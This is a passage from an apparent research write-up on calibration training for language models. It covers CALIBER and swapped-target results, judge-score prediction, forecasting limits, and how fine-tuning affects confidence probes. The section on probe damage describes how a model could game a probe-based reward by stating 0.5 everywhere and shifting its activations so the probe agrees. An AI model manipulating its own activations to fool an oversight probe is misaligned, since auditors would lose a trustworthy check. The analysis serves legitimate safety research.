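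The table gives the ECE of the confidence stated after the answer. In the comparison methods, the model states its confidence once, and the table shows the best of these methods for each test. In the "swapped" version, the model states its confidence twice, but with the two targets exchanged.

| Test and model size | Best single-confidence method | CALIBER | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
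| Mathematics, 30B | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 7B | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 30B | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.128 |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA, 7B | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.529 |
| SimpleQA, 30B | 0.374 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

CALIBER halved the smaller model's calibration error on mathematics, but the swapped version did slightly better, so matching each target to its position can't explain that gain. The evidence for matching comes from the other three sets, where CALIBER always beat the swapped version. Finlay and colleagues also chose which training checkpoint to report using the same mathematics questions they tested on, so the mathematics figures somewhat overstate how well every method performs.

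Such training can fail badly on unfamiliar questions. With CALIBER, the smaller model answered 5% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.163. It would have had a better score, about 0.048, if it had stated a confidence of 0.05 for every answer.

The target Finlay and colleagues use for confidence before reasoning would also be right on average for forecasts, though they didn't test any. Suppose three of eight rollouts name Svyrydenko, who has a 30% chance of being confirmed, and five name Shmyhal, who has a 50% chance of staying. The share of correct rollouts will be 0.375 if she is confirmed, 0.625 if he stays and 0 if someone else gets the job. Its average is 0.3 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.425, which is the model's real chance of being right. CALIBER penalizes squared error, so stating 0.425 gets the highest reward on average. As with DCPO, though, sampling more rollouts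 wouldn't remove the noise from having only one outcome.

### Predicting a judge's scores

A model that already has the relevant information should need few examples to learn to report it. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on open-ended writing tasks. They asked Qwen3-4B-Base to answer a prompt and predict the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 would give its answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

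With only a few examples in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.632 on the measure of agreement, which corresponds to an average error of roughly two points. The judge's score was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because judges seldom give very low scores. A model that assigned those scores low probability would beat it without evaluating its own answer.

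Zhang and colleagues then alternated between reinforcement learning, which improved the answers and the predictions together, and supervised training, which corrected only the tokens containing the predicted scores. Agreement rose to 0.731 with 160 different prompts, compared with 0.675 for reinforcement learning alone with about 5,000 prompts. The gains persisted when two other models did the judging. Each result comes from a single training run.

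The target in these tasks is another model's opinion, available at once as five detailed scores. The tasks are not forecasts or questions with known answers. A forecast's outcome carries much less information than those scores. If 160 resolved forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold 16, and the standard error of its success rate could be as high as 0.125. A probe trained on a much larger set would already have averaged out much of the noise, so 160 examples might then be enough to teach a model to state its estimates.

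### When the event itself is uncertain

The experiments with probe-targeted fine-tuning and CALIBER used questions whose answers were already fixed. A model asked for a country's capital either recalls it or doesn't, and its activations may differ between the two cases. If they do, training can teach the model to report the difference.

In forecasting, randomness in the events limits how well any reported confidence can rank the answers. If the events' true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a forecaster that knew every chance exactly would reach an AUROC of only 5/6, or about 0.83, because some likely events don't happen and some unlikely ones do. A forecaster that ranks its answers less well than a trivia model may therefore still be reporting everything that anyone could know.

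The activations can also be misleading about events, and training the model to report them accurately cannot fix this. If every article in the prompt describes Shmyhal as secure in his post, the model computes the same activations whether or not Zelensky has privately decided to replace him. The model may report its assessment faithfully and still be overconfident, because news coverage from that period predicts events less reliably than the coverage in its training data did.

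### What the training does to the probe

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can also change the activations that the probe was trained on. The information about confidence might become easier to read, move to a different direction in the activations, or be lost. If it moves, the original probe will perform worse, but a newly trained probe could still find it.

The risk depends on how the training uses the probe. In probe-targeted fine-tuning as described above, the targets come from the original model and stay fixed, so the model gains nothing by changing what the probe reads. Any damage is a side effect. The situation is worse if a reward compares the stated probability $p$ with the probe's current output on the model being trained:

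$$R=-(p-t_\theta)^2$$

Here $t_\theta$ is the probe's output, which depends on the model's weights $\theta$. The reward reaches its maximum of 0 whenever the model's stated confidence equals $t_\theta$. A model could achieve this by stating 0.5 for every forecast and shifting its activations so that the probe also gives 0.5, which would make both numbers useless.

The evidence on fixed targets is indirect. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained Llama-3.1-8B to state its confidence or to decide when to hand over a question. After training, the model's activations when it reported its confidence contained more information about its uncertainty over the answer options. This suggests that training can increase the information about uncertainty that activations carry. But the experiment measured uncertainty among answers, which isn't the same as the model's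 chance of being right.

In the mathematics experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, a probe on the model trained to state its confidence had a higher AUROC than a probe on the same model before that training. They trained a separate probe for each version, so the result doesn't show whether the original probe would still work on the trained model. They also caution that some of the problems used to train the new probe were also used to train the model. The main results of *Making LLMs Say What They Know* likewise don't include a test of the original probe on the fine-tuned model.

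None of these experiments tested forecasting models, so the effect of fine-tuning on a probe like EF-8B's is unknown. Measuring it would require running both the original probe and a newly trained one on the fine-tuned model with new questions. A drop in only the original probe's score would mean the signal had moved, while a drop in both scores would suggest it had weakened.

Even an undamaged probe would be less useful as a check on the stated probability, because the training makes the two agree even where the probe is wrong. An auditor would need other evidence, such as new outcomes.

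Researchers could protect the probe from direct damage by fine-tuning only the layers after the one it reads. EF-8B's main probe reads layer 21 of 36, and the activations there depend only on the text and the layers up to that point, so the probe would give the same estimate as before for any given text. But training only the later layers might not be enough to make the model state that estimate, and the model might still write different reasoning, which would change the activations the probe reads.
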